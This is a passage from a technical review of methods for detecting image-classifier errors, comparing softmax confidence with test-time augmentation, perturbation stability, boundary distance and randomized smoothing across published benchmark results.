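ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to predict the probability of the true class, did slightly better than plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 (0.53% error against 0.56%, averaged over all coverage levels) but much worse on the wildlife photographs (14.3% against 6.2%). None of the benchmark's 13 scores used altered copies of the input, so the results don't show whether perturbation spread does better.

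Jaeger and colleagues also found that a common way of computing softmax confidence makes it look worse than it is. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.99999999 rounds to 1, so many very confident predictions are tied at exactly 1. For one highly accurate network on CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of the predictions, and the AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.949 at 64 bits. Temperature scaling before the softmax also reduces the problem, and in this case it can improve the ranking, because it keeps apart values that would otherwise round to the same number. A study that compared a perturbation score with the 32-bit confidence could report a large gain that came only from rounding.

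Softmax confidence remains hard to beat in more recent work. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 that was right on 92.9% of the test images. On a separate set of 1,000 images, its average confidence was 0.981 and its accuracy 92.4%. Despite this overconfidence, it ranked its errors well:

| Score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.9230 |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 0.9233 |
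| Confidence and entropy combined | 0.9235 |
| Those two and feature distance combined | 0.8814 |
| Feature distance alone | 0.8224 |

The feature distance is how far an image's internal representation in the network lies from the average for its predicted class. It is somewhat informative about errors, but adding it to entropy made the ranking worse. The 5,000 most trusted predictions included 8 errors when ranked by entropy alone and 34 when ranked by the combination. But the combination was better calibrated, with an ECE of 1.9% for its estimated error probabilities, against 2.6% for entropy. Gogulapati used one dataset and one training run, but the result suggests that adding perturbation spread to confidence could also make errors harder to find, even if the spread is informative on its own.

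There is also little room to improve on entropy for clean images of this kind. Entropy placed 700 of the network's 708 test errors in the less trusted half, leaving 8 in the other half.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, report similar results for networks that recognise actions from video and a separate record of motion. On one dataset, the AUROC was 0.883 for softmax confidence, 0.884 for the single-run score DOCTOR and 0.850 for a score computed from the raw logits. Wrong predictions were also more likely than correct ones to have a combined confidence below that from the video or the motion alone. This comparison resembles perturbation spread because both measure disagreement between versions of one input, but Liu and colleagues used it to train the network, not to score its predictions.

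### Errors with high confidence

Confidence is less reliable when the images differ from the training data. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC of the standard 110-layer network fell from 0.908 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.795 on corrupted ones.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, offer an explanation of why confidence misses some errors. One of their networks represents each image as 768 numbers, called features, and computes a single confidence from them. Around any given image, small changes in the features affect the confidence along only one direction. Small changes in the other 767 independent directions have almost no effect on the confidence, but some of them may be signs of an error.

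Most of the feature-based scores that Shin and Kim examined duplicated information already in the confidence. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the feature score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence. Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. It then measures how far the remaining components lie from those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with the confidence.

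Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks under 77 kinds of changed images. By their main measure, which is based on the risk-coverage curve, it matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and change. The gains were small where confidence already worked well. The average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for one of the best networks and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the weakest of the three they report in detail.

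CANARY cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim suggest adding other signals for these cases, such as the distance to the decision boundary, but did not try this. That distance may not help much, because an image typical of the wrong class probably lies far from the boundary and would be a stable error.

### Overconfidence near the decision boundary

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) link perturbation to calibration more directly in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. For each test image in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary by searching for the smallest change that would flip the predicted label. They then divided each dataset's images into ten equal groups by the size of this change and compared confidence with accuracy in each group.

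Both confidence and accuracy rose with distance from the decision boundary. Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally larger for easily flipped images. For the images hardest to flip, the ECE was close to zero. ImageNet was a partial exception, because the group closest to the boundary was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set may have reduced overfitting. They also found that the probabilities for easily flipped images varied more between five separately trained networks. This variation measures disagreement between models, not the spread over altered copies of an image.

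This does not yet show that the boundary distance finds errors that confidence misses. The network with tripled logits in the two-class example has much the same pattern, although the distance adds nothing to the ranking there. Its confidence is too high by 0.10 at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, by 0.22 at 0.5 and by 0.02 at 2. To show a gain, one would have to compare the error rates of images that have the same confidence but different distances.

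Qin and colleagues instead used the distance to improve training. They applied stronger label smoothing to images whose predictions were easier to flip, which lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 6.1% to 2.3%. Ordinary label smoothing lowered it to 2.8% and temperature scaling to 4.3%, so the distance helped, but most of the improvement came from smoothing. They evaluated calibration, agreement between training runs and the detection of images from other collections, but not the ranking of errors. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary label smoothing made that ranking worse.

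## Transformed images: the 2018 test on STL-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Bahat and Shakhnarovich ran an early direct test of whether altered copies of an image help to find a classifier's errors. They tested classifiers that other researchers had trained on STL-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and used only the classifiers' outputs.

### Five transformations and a divergence score

The test used five altered copies of each image: a left-to-right flip, a horizontal blur over 3 pixels, a greyscale version, one with 1.3 times the contrast, and one with a gamma correction that raises each pixel value to the power 0.85, which brightens the middle tones.

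Their simplest score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities for the original and those for one copy. On STL-10, with a classifier that was right on 72% of the images, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.807. The divergence did about as well for most of the copies:

| Copy | Flip | Contrast | Blur | Gamma | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the divergence | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.797 | 0.787 | 0.708 |

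Only the mirrored copy beat softmax confidence, by 0.002. Greyscale was much worse, perhaps because removing the colour also changes the output for many correctly classified images.

Scores with equal AUROCs can still miss different errors, so combining the divergence with the confidence might help. Many of the five divergences were only weakly correlated with one another, which suggests that the transformed copies carry partly different information. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained a second network instead of looking for a rule to combine the divergences.

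### A detector trained on sorted logits

The second network, the detector, estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong. It has two hidden layers of 70 units each. Its input is the classifier's logits for the original image and all five copies.

Suppose the classes are fox, cat and dog, in that order. The logits are 1, 4 and 2 for the original and 1, 2 and 4 for the mirrored copy. Sorting the original's logits from highest to lowest gives the order cat, dog, fox, and every copy's logits are put in that same order. The original becomes 4, 2, 1 and the mirrored copy becomes 2, 4, 1. The mirrored copy's logits are out of order because the label has changed from cat to dog. If each image's logits were sorted separately, both would be 4, 2, 1 and the change of label would disappear.

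The detector receives only the first 5 columns for STL-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. With six versions of each image, that makes 30, 60 or 120 numbers. The sorting hides which class is which, so the detector can apply what it learns about one class to all the others. Bahat and Shakhnarovich found that sorting usually improved the results. But it also prevents the detector from learning, for example, that this classifier often mistakes cats for dogs. If the classifier confidently gives the same wrong label to all six versions, the detector's input looks just like that for a correct prediction. This detector is therefore less able to catch such errors than RED, whose second model also takes the example itself as input.

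The detector needs labelled images that the classifier has not trained on. A classifier makes fewer mistakes on its own training images and is more confident about them, so a detector trained on those images would learn from too few errors and from unusually high logits. Bahat and Shakhnarovich split the validation images in two, trained the detector on one part and tested it on the other. A more accurate classifier requires more labelled images because it makes fewer errors for the detector to learn from. On 1,000 held-out images, a classifier with 72% accuracy makes about 280 errors, while one with 95% accuracy makes about 50.

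### How much the copies added

The detector also works on the original image alone, which separates the benefit of training a detector from the benefit of adding the copies:

| Image collection | Classifier accuracy | Softmax confidence | Detector, original only | Detector, original and copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 72% | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59% | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
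| ImageNet | 81% | 0.842 | 0.866 | 0.875 |

The ImageNet figure for softmax confidence comes from the 2019 paper by Bahat and colleagues, which used the same classifier.

On STL-10, the full detector misranked 15.4% of the pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, compared with 19.3% for softmax confidence. Accuracy on the answered images, averaged over all coverage levels, rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 82.5% to 83.9%.

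The transformed copies account for 0.033 of the AUROC gain on STL-10, 0.016 on CIFAR-100 and 0.009 on ImageNet. The gain from training a detector on the original image alone increases across the same datasets, from 0.006 to 0.014 to 0.024. One possible reason is that the number of classes also rises, from 10 to 100 to 1,000. With more classes, the original output has more informative runner-up logits, which softmax confidence largely leaves out. But the datasets also differ in their images and classifiers, so the cause can't be determined from the table.

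On STL-10, Bahat and Shakhnarovich also gave the detector the original image and just one transformed copy. The mirrored copy raised the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.834, and each of the others raised it to between 0.821 and 0.825. The greyscale copy helped (0.822), although its divergence was a poor score by itself.

The transformed copies helped most when some test images came from classes the classifier had not been trained on. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained classifiers on eight of the ten STL-10 classes and tested them on all ten, so every prediction for the two missing classes was wrong. To give the detector examples of unfamiliar classes, they trained further classifiers that each lacked two more classes. Over ten choices of the missing pair, the average AUROC was 0.715 for softmax confidence, 0.716 for the detector on the original image alone and 0.762 for the detector with the copies. The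 classifiers averaged only 57% accuracy on the classes they were trained on.

### Spread or averaging

These results show that the classifier's outputs on altered copies contain information about errors that is missing from its output on the original, but not that this information lies in the spread. The detector receives the leading logits of all six versions and could use them in other ways, for example by averaging them to get a less noisy estimate of the classifier's confidence.

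Suppose one image has a logit margin of 3 on both the original and a copy, while another has a margin of 5 on the original and 1 on the copy. The margins average 3 for both images, but the spread is zero for the first and large for the second. A detector that had learned only to average would treat the two images alike. To tell the explanations apart, one could train one detector on the averaged logits and another on the original's logits plus a measure of spread. Bahat and Shakhnarovich did not run this comparison.

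Their later work makes averaging a serious possibility. In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) dropped the trained detector. They kept the class predicted on the original and used its average probability over the original and the copies as the confidence score. In the cat example from the first section, the five cat probabilities average 0.54. An image whose five cat probabilities were all 0.54 would get the same score with no spread.

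This simple average beat softmax confidence on every classifier they tried. They call their main measure AORC, but in their tables it has the same values as the AUROC:

| Image collection and classifier | Accuracy | Softmax confidence | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | 93.8% | 0.930 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-8 | 74.4% | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| STL-10, Wide-ResNet | 89.1% | 0.917 | 0.930 |
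| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.849 | 0.863 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt | 79.3% | 0.862 | 0.873 |
| SVHN, VGG-8 | 89.6% | 0.690 | 0.839 |

The gains are between 0.011 and 0.014 for both strong and weak classifiers on every collection except SVHN, which contains house-number digits. The method needs no detector, but it needs some labelled images to choose which transformations to average. Bahat and Shakhnarovich used a small labelled subset of each collection for this and ended up with 13 to 40 versions of each image.

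The SVHN result is harder to interpret. Its softmax baseline of 0.690 is unusually low, given that Granese and colleagues measured 0.923 on the same collection with a more accurate classifier. The transformations are also drastic, with shifts of up to 14 pixels in images 32 pixels wide. Averaging over the transformed copies made errors much easier to find, but when Bahat and Shakhnarovich also used the averaged output to choose the label, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 76.6%. At an error rate of 1% on the answered images, coverage on SVHN rose from 17% to 56%, whereas on ImageNet, with ResNeXt, it rose by only 1.7 percentage points.

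*Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) applies altered copies of an image to a method that returns a set of labels, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Combining the predictions on the copies with weights learned from held-out labelled images gave smaller sets than a plain average under one way of building the sets, but no significant improvement under another.

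### The raw divergence in the 2019 paper

Bahat and colleagues tested the divergence again in 2019. They focused mainly on images altered on purpose to fool a classifier, which the divergence detected far better than ordinary errors. For ordinary errors they computed it from the mirrored copy alone, and it beat softmax confidence in four of six comparisons. On ImageNet its AUROC was 0.852, against 0.842 for softmax confidence. When they counted a prediction as right if the correct class was among the five most likely, the scores were 0.823 and 0.806. The learned detector reached 0.875 and 0.884 respectively.

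The 2019 paper describes a detector with 30 units per layer, compared with 70 in the 2018 paper, yet all its AUROCs match the 2018 paper's to three decimals. The detector results are therefore probably from the same experiment and do not count as a replication.

A classifier trained with mirrored images might already ignore mirroring, which would weaken the signal. Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with mirrored images and one without, and found no meaningful difference in error detection. The 2020 paper found a small difference on STL-10. Averaging over the original and its mirrored copy raised the AUROC by 0.003 for a classifier trained with mirrored images and by 0.014 for one trained without them. With the full set of copies, the gains were closer, at 0.013 and 0.018.

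### Dropout and distance-based scores

The classifiers for STL-10 and CIFAR-100 came from Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*. Their score looks at the training images nearest to the input, measured by the features in the network's second-to-last layer. If $f(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, and $x^j$ is a neighbour with label $y^j$, the score is

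$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y^j=\hat y} e^{-\lVert f(x)-f(x^j)\rVert}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\lVert f(x)-f(x^j)\rVert}}$$

Suppose the prediction is "cat" and the three nearest images are two cats at distance 1 and a dog at distance 2. The score is 0.74/0.87, or about 0.84. A high score means the input lies among training images of the predicted class. Unlike the divergence, the score requires access to the network's features and a stored set of training images.

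Mandelbaum and Weinshall found that the distance score works best when the training method suits it. One such method is adversarial training, which adds images altered to make the network err. The AUROCs for classifiers with standard and adversarial training were:

| Score | STL-10, standard | STL-10, adversarial | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
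| Divergence, mirrored copy | 0.814 | 0.801 | 0.835 | 0.825 |
| Dropout | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.834 | 0.847 |
| Distance | 0.786 | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.858 |
| Detector, original only | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Detector, original and copies | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.869 |

Some STL-10 figures differ from the earlier ones by 0.001, and the figure for the mirrored copy was 0.809 in 2018 and 0.814 in 2019. Only comparisons within a column are fair, because different classifiers make different errors. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) also points out this problem.

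Dropout was within 0.005 of softmax confidence in every column, even though Mandelbaum and Weinshall ran each image 100 times and averaged the outputs. According to the 2020 paper, an earlier study by Geifman and El-Yaniv used the variance over dropout runs instead. That score matched softmax confidence on the CIFAR datasets and was significantly worse on ImageNet.

The distance score was worse than softmax confidence after standard training and much better after adversarial training. On the adversarially trained STL-10 classifier, it nearly matched the full detector (0.866 against 0.868). The divergence did the opposite and fell below softmax confidence on both adversarially trained classifiers, probably because adversarial training makes the outputs steadier for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

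### Weak classifiers

The classifiers for the two smaller datasets were weak by later standards, with accuracies of about 72% on STL-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100. Mandelbaum and Weinshall used small networks, shrank the STL-10 photographs from 96 to 32 pixels a side, and trained on CIFAR-100 without the usual data augmentation. On ImageNet, where the classifier was stronger, the transformed images added only 0.009 to the detector's AUROC.

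Two later comparisons include stronger classifiers. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, tested the distance to the decision boundary. Kalita and Singh tested label stability, including on classifiers with 94.5% to 98.2% accuracy on STL-10.

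## Distance to the boundary as an error signal: the 2025 experiments

If mirroring or blurring an image changes the label a network gives it, the image probably lies near a decision boundary, but this does not show how near. The distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the label. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated this distance for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They used DeepFool, an algorithm that treats the network as linear around the image, steps to the nearest boundary of this simplified network, and repeats until the label changes. The size of the total change is an upper limit on the true distance, because a smaller change may also alter the label.

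In samples of 1,000 images, the misclassified ones lay much closer to the boundary on average than the correctly classified ones. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training causes this. The loss penalises wrong predictions, so each round of training pushes the boundary towards the images that the network still gets wrong. The boundary passes some of them, which are then classified correctly, and ends up close to the others. This explains the pattern only for training images, because test images don't affect the boundary. The same pattern would appear in test images only if the misclassified ones resemble training images that were hard to classify.

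Mickisch and colleagues thought the distance might help detect errors, and noted that the networks were usually highly confident in both their correct and incorrect predictions. But they compared averages and distributions, and did not test whether the distance ranks errors better than confidence does.

### Why random noise is a poor ruler

Adding random noise to an image and counting how often the label flips would be simpler. In the one-dimensional example, the flip rate depended directly on the distance, because all the noise moved the input towards or away from the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). If each number receives independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, the total length of the noise is about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, but the part perpendicular to a given flat boundary still has a standard deviation of only 1. Almost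 all the movement is parallel to the boundary and cannot change the label.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a limit on how often random noise can cross such a boundary. Suppose an image of $n$ numbers lies at distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat boundary, and a random point is drawn uniformly from the ball of radius $\delta \geq \varepsilon$ around it. Then

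$$P(\text{the point lies across the boundary}) \leq \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

If a ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, at most 49.5% of its points can fall on the other side when the input has two numbers, and at most about one in ten million when it has 3,072.

Sutton and colleagues also tested real networks. They trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and used the network's gradient to search for the smallest change to each image that flipped its predicted class. The search succeeded for 90% of the test images. They tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images. When the random changes were up to twice as large as the one the search found, only 0.2% of the images flipped even once. The share was 2.6% at five times the size and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, only 2.5% of images flipped at ten times the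 size for one network and 1.4% for another.

If the boundary were flat, 2,000 tries at one in ten million would flip at most one image in 5,000, far fewer than the 41%. The boundaries must therefore curve around some images, or the gradient search missed shorter routes to the boundary. Even so, the flip rate under noise mild enough to leave the picture recognisable would be zero for most images and could not rank them. Structured changes, such as the mild image operations Kalita and Singh used to measure label stability, might still work because they do not move an image in random directions.

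### Turning votes under noise into a distance

With much stronger noise, the flips become frequent enough to measure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, train a network on noisy images and then let noisy copies of each new image vote on its label. The label with the most votes is the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the copies, more than half, vote for the winner, no change smaller than

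$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so the formula runs the flip-rate calculation backwards. In the two-class example, the input at $x=1$ kept its label on 97.7% of copies with noise of 0.5. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is 2, the radius is 1, which is the true distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that the radius is always exact for a straight boundary. For any other shape it is a lower limit.

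The method is slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. They needed so many because even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about $p$. At a 0.1% risk of certifying too large a radius, 100 unanimous copies certify a radius of only $1.5\sigma$, and 100,000 certify $3.8\sigma$. All images with unanimous votes therefore get the same radius, and the score cannot rank them against one another. Stronger noise certifies larger distances but lowers the classifier's accuracy, which on ImageNet was 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

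The radius certifies that the label is stable, not that it is correct. A network that labelled every picture "cat" would get the largest possible radius even for pictures of dogs, because the vote would always be unanimous. Cohen and colleagues therefore report the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified, which requires knowing the right labels. On ImageNet this share was 49% for changes of size 0.5, enough to change one pixel value by half its full range.

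### Following the gradient

The gradient gives a much more efficient direction than random noise because it shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would make the current prediction more or less likely. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on networks, moves every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that makes the prediction less likely. If all 3,072 values influenced the gap between two logits equally, this would change the gap about 55 times as much as moving each value up or down at random by the same amount.

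In *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021) measured perturbation spread by moving an input back and forth along this direction in about 20 even steps. They scored the disagreement among the outputs as the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. Inputs close to the boundary cross it during the sweep and score high. The method works only with two classes. The gradients for the two possible labels then point in exactly opposite directions, so a sweep both ways covers the same line whichever label is right.

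Alarab and Prakoonwit tested the sweep on records of Bitcoin transactions and Ethereum accounts, some fraudulent. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.80 on the Bitcoin data, where three other uncertainty methods, including dropout, reached at most 0.75. On the Ethereum data it was 0.88, again the best of the four. But the comparison did not include plain softmax confidence, and each method was scored on the errors of its own trained network. The results therefore don't show whether the sweep finds errors that confidence misses.

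Yan and Weng made that comparison for images with many classes. They measure a change by the largest amount it alters any single pixel value. Their first method computes the gradient direction once, doubles the step until the label changes, and then halves the interval between the last step that kept the label and the first that changed it. This takes 25 runs of the network. Their second method replaces the search with a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.

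Suppose an image has logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0.5 for fox. After a step of 0.01 along the gradient direction, the logits are 2.6, 2.1 and 1.5. Dividing the changes by 0.01 gives rates of −40, 10 and 100 per unit of step. If these rates stay constant, the logits after a step of $t$ are

$$3-40t, \qquad 2+10t, \qquad 0.5+100t$$

Dog catches up with cat when $3-40t = 2+10t$, at $t = 1/50 = 0.020$. Fox catches up when $3-40t = 0.5+100t$, at $t = 2.5/140 \approx 0.018$. The nearest boundary along this direction is therefore the one with fox, although dog is the runner-up on the original image. In general, with logits $z_i$ that change at rates $z_i'$, class $i$ catches up with the predicted class $\hat y$ at

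$$t_i = \frac{z_{\hat y}-z_i}{z_i'-z_{\hat y}'}$$

if the denominator is positive, and never otherwise. The estimated distance is the smallest $t_i$. The formula printed in Yan and Weng's paper has the denominator the other way round. Applied literally, it would give −0.020 and −0.018 here and conclude that neither class ever catches up. This is probably a misprint, since the fast method detected errors almost as well as the full search in their tests.

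### How the distance differs from the margin

The distance estimate divides a logit gap by the speed at which the gap closes. Tripling all the logits triples both, so the distance stays the same, as in the two-class example. The distance can rank images differently from the logit margin only because the speed differs between images. A gap of 2 that closes at a rate of 100 gives a distance of 0.02, while the same gap closing at 400 gives 0.005. The distance could therefore help find some confident predictions that are unusually fragile.

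A distance measured inside the network loses most of this advantage. The last layer of a network computes each logit from the features $h$ as a weighted sum $w_i \cdot h + b_i$, so the boundaries between classes are flat there. *A Systematic Analysis* gives the formula in full: for the predicted class $m$ and a rival $k$, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) states the distance as

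$$D = \frac{|(w_m-w_k)\cdot h + b_m-b_k|}{\lVert w_m-w_k\rVert}$$

In the formula for an image's distance to the boundary between two classes, the numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator is the same for every image with that pair of classes. The fDBD score averages these distances over all classes other than the predicted one and divides by how far the image's features lie from the training average. The distance formula helps explain why Shin and Kim found such scores largely redundant with softmax confidence.

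### Distance against one-run scores

Yan and Weng compared the distance with softmax confidence and three other scores that need no search.

ODIN divides the logits by a temperature, moves the input a small, fixed step along the gradient that raises the softmax confidence, and measures the confidence there. The boundary distance is instead the size of the step needed to change the predicted label.

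DOCTOR, by Granese and colleagues, sums the squares of the class probabilities. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.54, while 0.7, 0.3 and 0 give 0.58, so DOCTOR rates the second prediction as more reliable, although both have a confidence of 0.7. With two classes, it ranks predictions exactly as confidence does.

Rel-U, by Dadalto and colleagues, multiplies the probabilities of each pair of classes and takes a weighted sum of the products. It learns the weights from labelled predictions, giving a pair a high weight if its two classes often share the probability in wrong predictions but rarely in right ones. A 0.7/0.3 split between cat and dog can then get a higher error score than the same split between cat and truck. With equal weights, Rel-U reduces to DOCTOR. Dadalto and colleagues report similar AUROCs for all these scores, with Rel-U ahead mainly in accepting fewer errors at a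 fixed threshold.

These are the results for a network called WideResNet-28 that was right on 97.6% of CIFAR-10 images after standard training:

| Score | AUROC for errors | Error rate averaged over all coverage levels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.898 | 0.44% |
| ODIN | 0.913 | 0.35% |
| DOCTOR | 0.887 | 0.55% |
| Rel-U | 0.809 | 0.85% |
| Boundary distance (search) | 0.926 | 0.41% |

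The distance has the highest AUROC, but ODIN has a lower average error rate. The distance's lead over softmax confidence may also be partly an artefact. Yan and Weng allowed the confidence baseline a gradient step too, so it differs from ODIN only in temperature, and tuning the temperature alone closed about half of the AUROC gap. One possible cause is the 32-bit rounding problem that Jaeger and colleagues found, which a higher temperature reduces.

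Rel-U probably did poorly because it had too few examples. Yan and Weng trained it on 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, which at this accuracy contain about 25 errors. Rel-U had to use those to set the weights for 45 pairs of classes.

### Training a network to keep its errors near the boundary

Since the distance separates right from wrong predictions to some degree, Yan and Weng looked for a way of training that would separate them further. They first tried adversarial training, which trains on images shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. They also tried the reverse, shifting images in the direction that lowers it. For a network called ResNet18, the median distances, in ten-thousandths of a unit of pixel value, were:

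| Training | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | AUROC of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.9 | 1.7 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.4 | 4.9 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training multiplied the median distance to the boundary by 3.7 for correct predictions and by 2.9 for wrong ones. Longer distances do not by themselves raise the AUROC, which depends only on how the predictions rank by distance.

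When the network currently classifies a training image correctly, their method, radius-aware training, shifts the image in the harmful direction, which pushes the boundary away from it. When the network gets the image wrong, the method shifts it in the helpful direction. If a tiny shift changes the network's answer for a cat photograph from "dog" to "cat", this part of the loss is small, and training does less to change the answer for the original photograph. If the photograph lies deep in the dog region, the shift does not correct the answer and the loss stays large. The method therefore penalizes stable errors more than errors near the boundary.

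On the WideResNet, radius-aware training raised the AUROC of the distance from 0.926 to 0.959. Adversarial training, which had failed on ResNet18, reached 0.955, and reversed training reached 0.950. The 0.004 gap between radius-aware and adversarial training is within the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.007, respectively). The two methods may perform similarly because a large network eventually labels almost every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, and from then on radius-aware training treats nearly all images as adversarial training does.

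### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Radius-aware training also changes the network's softmax confidence. The last two columns below compare confidence and distance on the same retrained networks, so both scores have the same errors to find:

| Images and network | Confidence, standard training | Confidence, radius-aware training | Distance, radius-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.898 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
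| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 0.846 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

The distance scores 0.021 higher than confidence on the first network and 0.021 lower on the last. On CIFAR-100 the two perform almost equally well. The distance has a slightly lower AUROC, but it rejects slightly fewer correct predictions when the threshold catches 95% of the errors (34% against 36% on the WideResNet).

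On ImageNet the distance does worse than confidence by every measure, even when the confidence comes from the original network. Catching 95% of the errors means rejecting 53% of the right predictions with the distance, but 46% with the original network's confidence. Yan and Weng nevertheless write that their method beats all confidence-based scores on every combination of dataset and network, and they repeat on their project page that the distance "consistently outperforms baselines" on ImageNet. The ImageNet result supports only the weaker claim that radius-aware training slightly improved the AUROC of ordinary confidence, from 0.864 to 0.868.

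Yan and Weng do not explain the failure. A single gradient direction may be a poor guide when there are 999 rival classes, since the nearest boundary may lie in a quite different direction. On the WideResNet, recomputing the gradient at several steps of the search raised the score slightly, from 0.959 to 0.965, but cut the speed from 60 images per second to 9. The straight-line estimate reached 0.957 at 825 images per second, and softmax confidence reached 0.937 at 952. They report these comparisons only for CIFAR-10.

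It is also unclear how much of the improvement in confidence comes from the idea behind radius-aware training. The training recipe included mixup, a method of blending training images that Zhu and colleagues also tested. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, mixup alone raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.898 to 0.934, almost as far as radius-aware training did. On ResNet110, however, mixup alone lowered it from 0.924 to 0.899, while radius-aware training raised it to 0.941.

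### Predictions with high confidence

Yan and Weng also tested how well the scores find errors made with high confidence, which confidence itself is worst at finding. They kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold and raised the threshold step by step. Every score became worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones, but the distance declined less than the others. This is the most direct evidence in their paper that the distance contains information missing from confidence. The distance also kept its lead on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, after they tuned the scores on clean images only. Neither test included ImageNet.

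## Stability against softmax confidence: the 201 evaluations of October 2026

Searching for the nearest decision boundary requires the network's gradients, and on ImageNet the resulting distance was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors. Kalita and Singh tested how stable a prediction is under mild changes to the image, which requires only the network's outputs. They compared this stability with softmax confidence in 201 evaluations and did not measure boundary distance. On ordinary images, confidence detected errors better in every family of networks they tried. The perturbed copies helped mainly when noise in the images had made confidence misleading.

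### Six mild changes

Each image gets six altered copies. The table lists the changes and the share of copies whose label flipped, averaged over four convolutional networks:

| Change | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel scenes | OCTMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 9.8% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 21.9% |
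| Contrast × 1.1 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 9.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

The Intel collection has photographs of six kinds of scene, and OCTMNIST has retinal scans. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. On CIFAR-10, brightening changes pixel values about twice as much as JPEG compression does, but it flips about an eighth as many labels. The 2-degree rotation leaves the retinal scans unchanged because they are only 28 pixels wide. It shifts each pixel by less than half a pixel both horizontally and vertically, so rounding to the nearest pixel restores the original image.

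To check that the changes did not affect the correct label, Kalita and Singh showed 420 images, 60 of them unaltered, to a vision-language model. The model classified every image as its original class. The check did not include the retinal scans, and no person repeated it.

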